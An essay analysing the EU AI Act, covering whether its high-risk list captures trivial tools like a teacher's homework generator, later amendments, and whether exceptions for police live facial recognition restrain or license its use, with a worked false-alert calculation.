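Grimm imagines a maths teacher who spends a weekend building a tool that generates homework to suit each pupil's level, based on a quiz at the end of each week. Grimm made a version in 20 minutes. He thinks the tool would be high-risk under the AI Act, which lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a pupil's learning. The teacher would then need a risk management system, data governance measures and an entry in an EU database. A teacher at a public school would also need an assessment of the tool's effects on fundamental rights. Grimm argues that nobody can predict the uses of AI any better than people in 1882 could predict the uses of electricity, and that ordinary people will trigger the rules thousands of times a week.

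He says he is not a lawyer, and one of his readers objected that a tool built with AI might not use any AI when it runs, in which case the Act would not cover it. That may be true of a simple quiz that picks exercises from a fixed set, but not of one where a language model writes the homework. Article 6 of the Act also has an exemption that was missing from the 2021 proposal. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But systems that profile people cannot use the exemption, and tracking what each pupil can do may well count as profiling. The teacher would need legal advice, and getting it would take far longer than building the tool.

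Bershidsky's 2019 test was whether a decision can affect someone's rights. He never discussed Grimm's case, but his test would probably exempt the homework tool, since a pupil who gets the wrong exercises on Friday can get better ones the next week. It would cover software that marks an entrance exam. This seems a more sensible result than the list produces, but companies would find it harder to tell whether the test applies to them than to check a list. Legal uncertainty is already among the main reasons companies give for staying away from AI.

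The list is also less fixed than Grimm suggests. Article 7 lets the Commission add, change or remove uses without a new law, although additions must fall within the areas already listed. Larger changes have needed legislation. The 2021 proposal had no separate chapter on general-purpose models, and Parliament and the national governments added one before they adopted the Act. They had good reason, since the same model can draft a poem or rank job applicants. Laurent asked whether a lawyer who files a motion full of cases invented by ChatGPT is using the product as intended or misusing it, which is hard to answer under rules built around intended uses. The EU can correct its list, but the corrections come after the harm, as with the 2026 prohibition of "nudification" apps, which make people in photographs appear naked.

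The same amendments narrowed part of the high-risk category. An AI system now counts as a safety component only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes software that only makes a product more efficient or convenient. Another of Grimm's examples is a small water utility that predicts demand and adjusts valves to stop pipes bursting. The new definition would probably cover a system that prevents bursts, because it protects property, but probably not one that only predicts demand.

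Grimm would rather let people experiment, observe the effects and have national governments step in where the harm outweighs the benefit. This is reasonable for homework but works less well for credit scoring, where rejected applicants see only their own refusal, not the pattern across thousands of decisions. Somebody has to keep the records that would reveal that pattern, and record-keeping is one of the duties Grimm wants to remove.

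The EU database could show who is right once it has enough entries. If most of them are homework and staff-rota tools that never hurt anyone, the list is too broad. It covers the wrong uses if a large share of serious incidents involve unlisted ones. Regulators would also need to know how long small developers spend working out whether the rules apply to them, which no register records.

### Do exceptions restrain facial recognition or license it?

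The case for exceptions rests on emergencies such as a kidnapped child or a gunman on the loose. Laurent doubted in 2019 that facial recognition helps much in practice. It did not identify the 2013 Boston Marathon bombers, although their photographs were on file. The man who drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice in 2016 was not on France's security watch list, so there would have been nothing to match his face against.

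Accuracy is a further problem, because almost everyone who walks past a police camera is innocent. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 100,000 people pass through a station and 20 of them are on a watch list. The software recognises all 20 but also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others, or about 100 people. Five out of six alerts are then false:

100 / (100 + 20) ≈ 83%

This problem is hard to see in small trials. In February 2019 the city of Nice tested a system on 5,000 carnival visitors with a database of 50 faces, and reported perfect results. Software with the same error rate would have produced about five false alerts there, and 50 correct ones if everyone in the database had walked past.

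Laurent cited a review of trials by the London police in which 63.6 percent of the matches that a human operator had judged credible turned out to be wrong. The software has improved since 2019, so the figure is no guide to today's error rates. It still raises doubts about how well human review catches mistakes, and Bershidsky relied heavily on human review.

Bershidsky named police stop-and-frisk searches as a decision that should not depend on a black box. A strict reading would rule out most modern facial recognition, since nobody can follow the steps by which a neural network matches two faces. A looser reading would let an officer show the suspect the two photographs and hear any objection. On either reading, his argument appears to protect the person whom the police stop but do little for the other 99,880 people in the station, who may never learn that a camera checked their faces and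 have no decision to appeal. The data protection authorities were worried about these people too, so they wanted a ban rather than a better procedure.

The AI Act kept the prohibition on live identification by police, along with the three exceptions. Under Article 5, police may use it to find a suspect only if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three in the 2021 proposal, and they must normally assess the effects on fundamental rights first. The prohibition still does not cover shops and stadiums. The Act also bans some practices that the proposal would have allowed, as listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV, and employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions. The ban on social scoring now covers companies as well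 as public authorities.

The 2021 proposal required two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acted on it. Article 14 of the Act keeps this requirement but lets EU or national law waive it for the police where it would be disproportionate. The requirement is also among the high-risk rules postponed to December 2027. The prohibition has been in force since February 2025, but most of the AI Act's safeguards for the biometric systems that remain legal, including searches of recorded footage, have not taken effect.

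Whether this amounts to a licence depends on what police could do before. Laurent described a patchwork in which a school's facial recognition trial led to a fine in Sweden, while a Danish football stadium could scan its visitors. The mayor of Nice complained of a legal grey area and wanted new rules so that the city could use the technology by the 2024 Olympics. A law with exceptions encourages a mayor like that, because it sets out how the city can proceed lawfully. To find a missing child within the hour, police also need the cameras, software and watch list in place beforehand. Once a city has paid for all that, there will be pressure to use it for lesser crimes. But if a government never passes a law to permit the exceptions, its police are completely banned from live use.

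Each country could settle much of this by publishing how often its police asked for authorisation, how often a court refused, how many faces the cameras scanned, and how many people were stopped by mistake. A few missing-person searches a year and no growth in the watch lists would suggest restraint. If the number of uses rose each year, or police switched to searching recorded footage, Chander's warning would have been justified.
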